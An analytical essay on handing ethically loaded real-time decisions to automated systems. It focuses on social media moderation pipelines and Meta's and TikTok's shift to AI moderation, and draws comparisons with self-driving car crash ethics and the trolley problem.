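# Delegating real-time ethical decisions to automated systems: the case of social media moderation

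## Ethical decisions made by machines, and how moderation became one of them

Some choices that can harm or wrong people arise too quickly or too often for people to make them one at a time. Companies and armed forces hand many of these choices to automated systems. Once a system is set up, its output takes effect without anyone approving each case. A driverless car brakes or swerves when a cyclist falls in front of it. A warship's missile defence system can fire at an incoming object in the seconds before impact. A bank's fraud software blocks a card payment while the customer is still at the till.

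Social media platforms make similar decisions in enormous numbers. *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, defines content moderation as reviewing what users post and, where necessary, restricting, amplifying or deleting it. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok alone in the second quarter of 2026, and the company removed about 188.3 million of them. Software made nearly all of those removals.

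A choice is *ethically loaded* when it can harm, wrong or benefit someone, so that moral reasons apply to it whether or not the decider notices. A fraud filter may contain no rule about hardship, but wrongly blocking a payment can leave someone without medicine. Saying that a machine "decides" here means only that its output settles what happens next.

A *real-time decision* must take effect while the event it concerns is still unfolding. Live broadcasts are the clearest case on social media, and TikTok interrupted 80,640 of them in Kenya in that same quarter. A recorded video also unfolds, in a sense, because the harm or good it does depends on how many people see it. The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026) reports that 57.4% of the videos TikTok removed in Korea in the first quarter of 2026 had no views when they came down, and 84.4% had 100 or fewer.

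### One video, from upload to appeal

Suppose a man films soldiers firing on a crowd and uploads the video. The video is news, and it may later be evidence in a trial. If an armed group sets the same footage to a recruiting song, it becomes propaganda. Platform rules generally allow such footage as news or evidence but forbid it as propaganda, although the images hardly differ.

In an early check, software computes a *hash* of the video, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and looks for a close match among the hashes of material the platform has already identified as forbidden. This catches copies and near copies, but it can also wrongly flag the witness's own upload if the armed group's version is already in the database.

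If nothing matches, the video passes to one or more *classifiers*. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples, and it gives each post a *score* for how likely the post is to break a particular rule. TikTok's systems draw on images, sound, keywords, links and body posture, so a cigarette and the position of a hand can together count as a sign of smoking. The shooting video would probably score high for violence, but its score for terrorist propaganda is harder to guess.

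What happens next depends on the *threshold*, the score above which the system acts, and a platform may set more than one. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate speech classifiers with two. Above the lower threshold a post could go to a human reviewer, and only at a very high level of confidence did the system remove it unaided. Other classifiers put a warning screen over graphic material and leave it up. To take invented numbers, let the platform send posts to a reviewer from 0.70 and remove them outright from 0.95. The man's video scores 0.88, so it joins the reviewers' queue. Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* sketches the same three outcomes: a post stays up, comes down or goes to a person. (The Oversight Board is the body that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up and funds to review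 its moderation decisions independently.)

The reviewer watches the clip and applies the platform's written rules. TikTok supplements its rules with regional playbooks for local law, language and custom. It says it sends human reviewers misinformation, bullying and anything that needs cultural or linguistic context, because its software may struggle to tell kombucha from alcohol or a religious symbol from an extremist logo.

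Many posts never reach a human reviewer, even after a user reports them. *Facebook's content-review black hole* (Axios, 2023) reports that Meta said it chose which posts would go without human review partly by how serious a threat they seemed to pose and how widely they were likely to spread. Meta declined to say how many user reports no reviewer saw.

If the platform removes the video, it notifies the man and he can appeal. Some appeals succeed, and TikTok restored 8.8 million videos after further review in the first quarter of 2026. But if a witness's video of a shooting is restored a week later, it may be too late to make a difference.

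The system makes a *false positive* error when it removes the witness's video, which the rules permit, and a *false negative* error when it leaves up the armed group's version, which they prohibit. Both kinds of mistake have happened. After Google began using machine learning to remove terrorist content in 2017, civil society groups noticed human rights documentation disappearing from YouTube and other platforms. Kayyali writes that one project, the Syrian Archive's Lost and Found, has helped restore more than 650,000 pieces of this material.

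Stenzel and colleagues recount the case of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian professor who was murdered in 2021. Hate speech and disinformation about him had circulated repeatedly on Facebook. Users reported the posts several times, but the platform left them up, so the difficulty was evidently not in finding them. The case later became the basis of a lawsuit against Meta.

### How platforms automated the work

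Before automation, users reported posts and hired reviewers looked at them. Platforms first automated the detection of copies, which requires no interpretation. YouTube announced Content ID, which matches uploads against copyrighted works, in 2007. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which recognises known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft, YouTube, Google and Facebook announced a shared hash database for terrorist content in 2016, and it grew into an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. All these tools can detect only material that someone has already identified.

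Trained classifiers removed that limit but introduced guesswork. Kayyali dates the shift to June 2017, when Google announced that it would train new classifiers to detect and remove "terrorist and violent extremist content". Within a few years, machine learning had spread to more kinds of posts.

Platforms also began to report success in the same way. In August 2017, Google said that over 75% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the past month were taken down before anyone flagged them. Platforms still publish this figure, which has risen to 99.5% at TikTok. It shows how early the software acted but doesn't measure how often the software was right, and Google published no count of false positives with it.

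Automation has not grown steadily since then. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters took down a post. By raising this threshold, Meta was accepting more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives.

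On the same day, the company said it had started using *large language models* (LLMs) for a "second opinion" on some content before acting on it. An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text and can apply a written policy to a post, whereas a classifier can only compare the post with what it learned from examples.

LLMs soon did more than give second opinions. By May 2025, Meta had written in a quarterly report that it was beginning to see LLMs "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (quoted in WYSU, 2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a later test in which the newest models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than either the company's existing automation or its human reviewers. Impersonation is easier to judge than satire or the video of the shooting, because whether an account belongs to the celebrity is usually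 a matter of fact.

### Meta's plan of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement across its apps over the next few years. The systems would handle work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics (Meta, 2026). The company would also rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) mentions Accenture as one of the firms that supply reviewers. Meta has thousands of contractors worldwide, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, and Meta did not say how many would go.

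Meta also presented the change as a way to moderate content in more languages. Its earlier systems covered around 80 languages, and it says the new ones work in languages that 98% of people online speak.

Meta plans for people to keep writing the rules, training and testing the models, and making what it calls the most complex and high-impact decisions. Its two examples of such decisions are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, and do not include appeals over single posts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that users can still appeal decisions about single posts. The man with the shooting video can therefore appeal, but he has no assurance that a person will read his appeal unless Meta counts his case among the complex ones.

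Meta said it would compare each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and would move to what it calls AI-first enforcement only once the technology had consistently outperformed the existing systems in all of its tests. That is fairly strict for a company promise, but outsiders cannot check it without the tests. The early results Meta chose to publish cover scams, impersonation, hijacked accounts and sexual solicitation. They do not cover footage of violence, although graphic content is among the work Meta plans to hand over to the models.

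The Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) replied within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They saw benefits in the plan, including sparing reviewers the worst material. They urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and in conflict zones.

By June the change looked much faster than "the next few years" had suggested. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that LLMs had already taken over half of all human review requests. Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

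Other reports differ on the scope of that goal. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90% to review in general, including both posts and advertisements. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* applies it to only some types, as heise online does, and this narrower reading seems safer. The percentages are shares of tasks, not of employees as Hutchinson's headline suggests.

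Half of the review requests is also not half of all moderation, because hash matching and classifiers already settled a great many posts before any reviewer saw them. The LLMs are now taking over the next stage, the review queue that the shooting video entered with its score of 0.88. Until recently, a person would review a post with an uncertain score, at least if it reached the front of the queue, but now a second model may review it instead.

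Meta trained these models on past decisions by its human reviewers, so the models probably reproduce some of the reviewers' habits, good and bad. The company had been using Google's Gemini for the work and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. People who spoke to the Financial Times said the main motive was to save billions of dollars. Meta denies this and cites quality. Some employees complain that the rollout is too fast.

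Public data lag behind the change. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to deploy the new systems, but the report's enforcement figures cover the second half of 2025, before the March announcement.

### TikTok's figures and its shrinking teams

YouTube and X also combine automated detection with human reviewers. At TikTok the published figures show how little of the removing people still do.

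| TikTok worldwide, 2026 | First quarter (The Korea Times) | Second quarter (allAfrica) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 184 million | 188.3 million |
| Share removed by automated systems | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| Share removed before any user report | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Videos restored | 8.8 million | 6.3 million |

These are the company's own numbers, and 97.4% is the highest automated share in its history. The drop in restored videos might reflect fewer mistakes, or it might reflect a difference in what was counted, since the first figure covers videos restored "following further review" and the second covers only those restored after successful appeals. Both figures may omit wrongly removed videos whose owners never complained. The automated share also varies by country. In Korea, automated systems made about 87% of removals in the first quarter, so the share made by people was roughly four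 times the worldwide figure.

Some enforcement happens before anything is posted. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, TikTok's US business blocked almost 65 million attempts to create spam accounts in the second quarter and removed over 14 million fake accounts. People could hardly have decided that many cases one by one.

Meanwhile TikTok is cutting the teams that handle the content its software leaves to people. It made some 400 moderators in London redundant in December 2025. In July 2026 it announced about 300 more cuts in Ireland, which it described as part of a global reorganisation that would use the latest technology, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'* reports that by August TikTok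 had also announced plans to lay off all 250 of its moderators in Nashville and close the office. In November, Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) described the company's turn to AI-first moderation and how dismissed workers were fighting back.

Some of those workers had helped prepare the change. Lynda Ouazar, a moderator who lost her job in London, told LBC that human teams and AI tools had reviewed the same footage so that TikTok could compare how each applied its rules. She said her team went through the results every week. TikTok had presented the exercise as a way to shield moderators from the most harmful material.

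The cuts are unlikely to affect only the cities where they are made. Capital notes that TikTok assigns material to moderators by language, not region, so a moderator in London or Nashville may well have reviewed an English-language video from Nairobi.

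## What it means to delegate a decision, and when the choice is made

To *delegate* a decision is to give another party the power to make it without checking back each time. Whoever delegates normally sets the terms, and can change them or take the power back. A moderator in London who removed a video from Nairobi was making a decision that TikTok had delegated to her. If TikTok's software removes the video instead, the company has delegated the same decision to a machine.

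A moderator who slows down a video to see a face is using a tool, because slowing it down doesn't determine what happens to the post. If a classifier shows her a score of 0.88 and she decides what to do with the post, she is taking advice. The platform delegates the decision when it removes the post based on the score alone. In practice, advice can gradually become delegation, since a moderator who has a few seconds per post and agrees with nearly every score formally makes the decision but mostly leaves it to the classifier.

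A platform *abdicates* when it hands over the power to decide and stops monitoring how the system uses that power, so that the platform could no longer correct the system or explain what it does. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* compares automated moderation with an aircraft's autopilot. The autopilot makes the corrections, but pilots still know how to fly. Similarly, people still write the moderation rules and review decisions on request. They have less control as each decision is carried out, but regain it through design and oversight. This is a fair description of delegation as long as people actually design and oversee the system. A company that had dismissed everyone able to check its software's decisions in Amharic would have abdicated for Amharic, even if it still checked decisions in English.

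### How much the platform hands over

At the lowest level of delegation, the machine carries out a fixed rule. Blocking a hash match requires no further judgment, because people have already judged the original video.

At the next level of delegation, the machine estimates a fact on which a rule depends. When TikTok's software checks for smoking, it has to determine whether the object between two fingers is a cigarette. It may get this wrong, but there is a right answer, which a person watching closely could usually find.

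At the highest grade, the machine interprets a rule or a value. Suppose the rules forbid praise of an armed group, and someone uploads the shooting video with a song added. Two people may agree on what the video contains but disagree about whether it praises the group. An LLM that removes the video under this rule has decided what counts as "praise", at least for this post.

The grade depends more on the decision than on the kind of software. A hate speech classifier produces a number, as a smoke detector does, but the classifier's number represents an interpretation, which the word "detects" makes sound like a measurement. The people who labelled the training examples had to decide which insults amounted to hatred, and the classifier applies the pattern of their decisions to new posts.

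A higher grade of delegation isn't always more dangerous. A fixed rule can do great harm if the list of forbidden videos includes a witness's footage, and many decisions that require interpretation can do little harm.

### Choices made before the event

Engineers distinguish *design time*, when people build and configure a system, from *run time*, when it operates. An automated decision takes effect at run time, but people may have made much of it at design time. The man's video of the shooting, which scored 0.88, was not removed automatically because someone had earlier set the threshold for removal at 0.95. If that person had chosen 0.85, the software would have removed his video and every other video scoring between 0.85 and 0.95. The score itself also depends on which videos the company collected for training and how people labelled them, and all of these people could make their choices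 without knowing that the man exists.

So a decision that looks instantaneous may have been largely made long before. The driverless car is a good test case, because choices made during its design can settle who gets hurt. Goodall (2014) notes in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a human driver can decide how to crash during the crash itself, but a programmer has defined the car's decision "ahead of time", perhaps years before.

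Goodall imagines an automated car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, in a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. This works if the bus swings back into its own lane, which is unlikely, and otherwise ends in a severe crash with the bus.

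To choose, the car needs some way of comparing the three paths, and Goodall offers a primitive formula:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X stands for a path, and x for a possible outcome of that path. P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes that path, and s(x) is the outcome's severity, expressed as a number. For each path, the car multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the path with the lowest total.

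An example with invented numbers shows where the moral choice is made. Suppose driving off the bridge scores 8 for harm, all of it to the car's passenger. The head-on crash scores 6, half for the passenger and half for the people on the bus. A failed squeeze scores 10, split the same way, but the squeeze has a 90% chance of failing, so it counts as 9. The car picks the lowest score and hits the bus. Now suppose the programmer had counted harm to people outside the car double, because they never chose to ride in it. The head-on crash rises to 9 and the squeeze to 13.5, while the bridge stays at 8, so the car drives off the bridge. The bus, the sensors and the probabilities are the same in both versions, and the car acts differently only because of a weight that someone entered at design time.

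### Reacting and planning

A driver startled by a small animal might swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thinks a criminal prosecution would be unlikely, since the driver made a forced, split-second reaction without malice or forethought. Programmers and carmakers don't have that excuse because they work under no urgent time pressure, so Lin expects better decisions from them.

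Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?* quotes Lin as saying, more sharply, that an instruction to make the same swerve "looks more like premeditated homicide". Lin is right that the programmer had time to think, but the description seems too strong for someone who is trying to reduce deaths and has no particular victim in mind. The World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* (2016) reports a milder version from Chris Gerdes, then at the US Department of Transportation, who said that self-driving cars shift the error from the driver to the programmer. This leaves open how much of the blame should shift too.

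The programmer also decides for every car that runs the software. Lin describes a car that is about to crash and can hit either a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm swerves towards him. A single driver who did this might be making the best choice available in an emergency, but a fleet of cars that always did it would penalise riders for wearing helmets, and some might stop wearing them. Similarly, in moderation, a classifier that has learned to misread a protest slogan may repeat the mistake on every post from the protest, whereas a reviewer who misreads it makes one mistake.

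Deciding in advance also has advantages. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, argues that people can check a clear policy for bias more easily than a series of individual judgements. People can test even an opaque system on many inputs, and nobody can bribe it. A self-driving car also can't just hand control back to the driver when something goes wrong. Lin cites simulator experiments in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to understand what was happening around them, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds.

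### Whether trolley cases fit

Much of this debate borrows from the *trolley problem*. In its best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may pull the switch, but that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to supply organs for five others. The problem is to explain why sacrificing one for five is permissible in some cases and not others.

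Philosophers disagree over whether the trolley problem helps with the ethics of self-driving cars. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reviews the dispute, in which Nyholm has taken part. In 2016 he and Jilles Smids pointed to three differences between the trolley problem and programming cars for accidents. First, the bystander is one person facing one emergency, while carmakers and others set a policy for future emergencies. Second, the bystander knows what each choice will cause, while a carmaker has to weigh risks. Third, discussions of the trolley problem usually set aside legal and moral responsibility, which a carmaker cannot do.

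Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that trolley cases require an unusual car, with enough control to choose whom it hits but not enough to avoid the crash. He thought the ethics of driverless cars had more to do with everyday situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing. He also thought that setting rules for roads everyone shares required a political answer, whereas trolley cases encourage people to look for a purely moral one.

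Goodall (2014) had already made a similar point about ordinary driving in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room lowers the cyclist's risk and raises the risk to oncoming traffic. Goodall counts this as an ethical decision, whether or not the driver thinks of it as one. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, makes the same point about how much distance a car keeps from others. Companies have to program these choices even though they are routine.

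*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* raises a more technical objection, arguing from vehicle dynamics that the car's best response to all such dilemmas is its best emergency stop. If so, a real car never has to choose between victims. Lin's examples, such as a wet road or a lorry close behind, show that stopping can be the wrong move, but they don't show that cars will often have to pick whom to hit.

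Real crashes so far give the sceptics some support. In 2016 a man died in a Tesla on autopilot when the car's sensors failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. The crash resulted from a factual error, not a choice between one person's life and another's.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Geoff Keeling replied to the sceptics that simplified cases can inform the design of cars even if no car ever meets one exactly. Lin defends such cases by comparing them to experiments. Researchers have sent spiders into space to learn how gravity affects their webs, and the experiment is still useful even though spiders don't live there. Nyholm now thinks that comparing trolley cases with real crashes is almost certain to be useful, because even working out where the comparison fails helps to clarify what matters in the crashes.

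The sceptics' examples are at least as useful as the trolley problem for understanding when the choice is made. A carmaker that sets how fast its cars approach a crossing distributes risk among millions of pedestrians and passengers without ever considering a dilemma. Setting a moderation threshold is more like setting that speed than like deciding whether to divert a trolley.

### Asking the public

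If someone has to choose in advance, perhaps we should ask the public. A team of psychologists and behavioural economists tried this with the Moral Machine, a website where visitors looked at cartoon-like pictures of a driverless car that was bound to kill someone and judged what it should do. For example, the car might kill three grandfathers if it went left or four toddlers if it went right.

In 2018 the team reported on almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. On average, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The countries fell into three broad clusters: Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many Asian countries, and stronger in the Southern one, which included much of Latin America. Countries also differed over whether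 people who broke traffic laws deserved less protection. The visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young men, so the averages can't simply be read as national opinion.

Related studies by the same researchers found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own car to protect its passenger. If a company gave each customer the car they asked for, its customers would therefore object to each other's cars.

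Nyholm reports that the team had a practical reason for consulting the public. If driverless cars eventually become much safer than ordinary ones, people will benefit only if they use them, and they may refuse cars whose behaviour they find unacceptable. John Harris answered that a society should settle matters of life and death by slow legal and moral deliberation, not by gut reactions to cartoons. Nassim JafariNaimi objected that the dilemmas reduce ethics to numbers and leave out the uncertainty of real situations.

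Harris seems right that a survey can't establish which choice is ethical. The public's preference for sparing the young conflicts with the code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, quoted by Lin, which forbids discrimination by age. Lin also doubts that German law could allow a company to sell a car that chose on that basis, because the constitution protects life and dignity. We can't determine from the survey whether the code or the public is mistaken. Similarly, most users in a country might want a platform to remove posts by a minority they despise, but that wouldn't make it right to remove them.

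### When an LLM interprets the rule

Rules set in advance can fail badly in cases their authors did not foresee. Goodall retells an example of Lin's in which a fallen branch blocks the lane. A sensible driver checks for traffic and crosses the double yellow line, but an automated car that strictly follows the law waits until someone clears the branch.

Suppose comedians rewrite the armed group's recruiting song to mock the group, and play it over the footage of the shooting. The people who wrote the rule against praising armed groups didn't anticipate this. If the footage is on the list of forbidden material, a hash match may block the video. A classifier may have learned that this melody over gunfire is usually propaganda, and give the video a high score. An LLM can read the rule and the new lyrics, and conclude that the rule against praise doesn't cover mockery.

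Earlier choices explain most of the outcome with the hash list and the classifier, even if nobody wanted that outcome, but they explain less of it with the LLM. People at the company chose the model, wrote the policy, ran the tests and decided that the model could act without a reviewer. At Meta, the training also used reviewers' past decisions. But none of these people decided that a parody using footage of real deaths may stay up; this was first determined when the model processed the post.

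Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives* quotes Lin, who distinguishes moral rules that programmers put into a car from behaviour that the car learns. He says only the programmed rules involve forethought and a deliberate decision. This view may understate the companies' responsibility. A platform that uses an LLM to interpret its rules knows that unforeseen posts will arrive, which is one reason to use an LLM. The platform has deliberately left the model to answer questions that the platform has not answered, much as it does when it hires a reviewer.

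Lin makes another observation that bears on this. In Go or chess, everyone knows what winning looks like. The makers of a Go program can't predict its moves, but they have fixed what the moves are for. A rule against "praise" gives an LLM a much vaguer target, and in hard cases the model has to fill in part of the aim as well as find the means. (Whether that deserves the name of moral judgement is a separate question.)

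The model's answer can also become policy without anyone adopting it. A reviewer who allows the parody decides only that case, and a colleague may decide a similar one differently. A model given a thousand similar parodies will probably treat most of them alike, so within a day the platform has a practice on parody that no one at the company has discussed. The company can find such practices by sampling the model's decisions. If it finds this one and leaves it in place, it has then made the choice itself, but only after the practice has affected the first thousand people.

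### Deciding on someone's behalf

In medicine, when a patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide about treatment, the decision is delegated to a *moral proxy*, often a relative. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, the philosopher Jason Millar (2015) proposes that we think of some machines in the same way. He rejects the common view that devices are morally neutral tools, and that moral questions therefore concern only the people who design and use them.

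Millar's main example is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. While the device is on, it attempts to resuscitate the patient every time, without asking her. Switching it off carries out a decision not to resuscitate. Choosing either setting answers a moral question, and Millar thinks the patient's own wishes should determine the choice. A good human proxy tries to convey what the patient would have wanted and keeps his own preferences out of it. If an engineer or a doctor fixes the setting against her wishes, the device is paternalistic toward her. Millar's dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, uses the comparison to apply norms from medical ethics to the design of machines and to separate permissible from impermissible delegation.

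The comparison works well for the defibrillator because the decision mainly concerns one person. It already fits less well when Millar applies it to a driverless car that must either hit a child or kill its passenger. He would let the passenger choose the setting in advance because the passenger's life is at risk, but the child's life is also at risk, and the child has no say in the choice.

The comparison with a proxy mostly does not hold on social media. A user who sets her own feed to hide graphic footage has something like a proxy, which acts on her wishes and which she can switch off. A system that removes a video of a shooting for everyone affects people whose wishes conflict. The man who filmed it wants people to see it, some viewers would rather not, and the families of the dead may disagree among themselves. No proxy could represent all their wishes, and the system applies the platform's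 policy instead.

A patient also chooses her medical proxy, or others choose one for her sake. The platform chooses its moderation system, partly for its own reasons, and users accept it along with the terms of service. That acceptance is much weaker than a patient's informed consent, which requires real options and the freedom to change one's mind. The man can appeal, or leave and lose his audience, but he cannot appoint a different system to decide about his video.

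## The argument from speed and scale

The usual defence of letting software decide about the man's video is that nobody else could decide soon enough. Spelled out, the argument from speed has four premises and a conclusion:

1. While a decision about a harmful post waits, the harm grows.
2. People cannot decide in time, or they decide badly because they have to hurry.
3. A machine decides well enough.
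4. Nobody can slow the event down at an acceptable price.
5. Therefore a machine should make the decision.

The argument from scale replaces the second premise with the claim that users publish more posts than people could ever judge, no matter how long each post could wait. Companies tend to treat the two arguments as one, although the arguments justify different things.

Each premise rules out an alternative to automation. If the harm did not grow, the platform could wait for a reviewer. If reviewers were quick enough, the platform could hire more of them, and if it could slow the event, it could give them more time. The conclusion is also vague, since "the decision" might mean deleting a post permanently or hiding it for half an hour.

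### How quickly the harm grows

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killing on Facebook Live. Facebook counted fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 before it removed the video, according to its deputy general counsel, Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. (Business Insider mentions a challenge to Facebook's claim that nobody reported it sooner.)

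Four thousand views is a small audience for Facebook, but at least one person had copied the video, and a user of 8chan, an imageboard popular with the far right, posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, or roughly 17 a second. Its software blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload, but the other 300,000 or so were removed only after they had appeared on the site. Removing the original half an hour earlier might have done more good than removing copies the next day, however quickly.

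Ordinary posts also spread mostly early on. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) tracked the public Facebook posts of 2,551 American news publishers and influencers around the time of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Posts received 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. In the weeks before the attack, posts that disappeared did so after a median of 21 hours. The researchers estimated that this prevented only 21% of the engagement those posts would otherwise have had. When Facebook began removing older posts six days after the attack, it prevented less than 1%. The researchers could not tell which posts Facebook had removed and which the publishers had deleted themselves.

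Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated about 10,000 accounts on a network taken from Twitter, where illegal posts spread until the platform removed them. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut illegal content by 95% or more compared with no removal. When it took a day, it cut the number of people reached by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made almost no difference.

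They also estimated real delays for illegal content from reports that platforms file in the EU. The expected delay was about 6 days at TikTok, 31 at Facebook and 286 at YouTube. More than 90% of YouTube's cases concerned copyright, so its figure is weak evidence of how long violent videos stay up. The simulation also assumed that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, which is surely wrong for some kinds of illegal content.

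Still, both studies suggest that delaying a decision increases harm mostly in a post's first hours, so a platform gains almost nothing by rushing a decision about a month-old post.

Much of the delay also comes before a post is detected. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms report acting within a day of being notified, so many of the posts that stayed up for weeks must have gone undetected during that time. Software that found them sooner would shorten the delay even if people still made every decision.

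### Whether people are too slow

In the Christchurch attack, finding the video took longer than judging it. Facebook's classifiers missed the broadcast because, as Rosen explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, they needed thousands of training examples and such footage was rare. A more sensitive system might also have flagged thousands of streamed video games, making the real attack harder to find.

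The first user report did not reach reviewers quickly either. Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos, but once a broadcast had ended, it gave priority only to reports that mentioned suicide, and this one did not. In Newstalk ZB's *Facebook responds to critics as they reveal livestream viewing figures*, a Facebook vice president says that the first alert came from the police, "within an hour". Once alerted, people at Facebook took the video down within minutes.

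No staff could have judged the copies at 17 videos a second, so Facebook left them to hash matching. This was difficult because the copies included more than 800 visually distinct versions, some filmed off screens and others edited to evade detection, so Facebook resorted to matching the soundtrack.

Facebook had also simplified the rule by banning the video even in news reports and in posts meant to raise awareness, although Rosen acknowledged that some people were sharing it to condemn the violence. This made moderation faster because the software did not have to determine why someone was sharing the video. Platforms normally take that reason into account, and the man who filmed the soldiers depends on their doing so.

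Few moderation decisions are as urgent as those a driverless car faces just before a crash, when there may be no time for a person to decide. A person can usually still make a moderation decision ten minutes later, although the delay has drawbacks.

The number of posts is the bigger obstacle. In *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, Gillespie (2018) observes that large platforms gave up on checking posts before publication and instead filter them afterwards. He quotes Del Harvey, a Twitter executive, who pointed out in 2014 that even if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone, the rest would still come to about 150,000 a month.

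TikTok would need about 480,000 reviewers on duty every day to watch all 42.2 billion videos its users published in one quarter, assuming each video lasts 30 seconds and each reviewer watches for eight hours a day without a break. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers at the time of the Christchurch attack. Nobody seriously proposes that people watch everything, so the practical question is how many of the doubtful posts they should see, which depends on the thresholds and budgets the platform sets.

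### Deciding in a hurry

A person who can decide in time may still decide badly. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes a transplant surgeon whose phone woke him at 3 a.m. A car crash had killed a kidney donor, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

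The article proposes a program that learns from a surgeon's own choices in hundreds of invented cases. It would then predict what he would choose if he were informed, clear-headed and unbiased. If that prediction differed from his choice at 3 a.m., he would have a reason to reconsider. But the program would only advise him: "The doctor still has to decide." So even if haste makes people judge badly, it doesn't follow that they should delegate the decision, because advice may be enough when there is a minute to take it.

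Psychologists have tested whether people judge moral questions differently in a hurry. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) gave trolley-type dilemmas and decisions about charity to over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task affected the answers.

Several earlier and smaller studies found that rushed people were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* considers the mundane explanation that people in a hurry may just say no to hard questions. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found the opposite effect of time pressure among 119 Japanese students. When they answered quickly, 52.9% accepted the sacrifice, compared with 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group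 discussion.

Findings on other kinds of moral choice are also mixed. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) found in experiments that time pressure made players of a cooperation game less inclined to carry out moral punishment at some cost to themselves. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) report that time pressure made people more likely to choose to help someone in trouble in imagined everyday situations.

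Even a consistent effect would not show that haste makes moral judgement worse, because none of these experiments can establish which answer was right. Someone who quickly refuses to push a stranger off a bridge may be correct. Haste more obviously keeps people from learning the facts. The surgeon had not read the charts, and a reviewer with a few seconds per post may never notice that the lyrics of a recruiting song have changed.

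### Conitzer's seven reasons

Conitzer gives seven reasons for automating decisions with a moral side, one of which is speed. He doesn't claim that any of them is sufficient, and for each one he considers what might limit the damage when the machine makes a mistake.

| Reason to automate | Conitzer's example | What might limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A car about to crash | Nothing built in, since nobody can review the decision first |
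| Scale | Whether to show someone a sensitive advertisement | People review samples, more often when more is at stake |
| Complex optimisation | Matching kidney donors with patients | People compare the machine's solution with their own |
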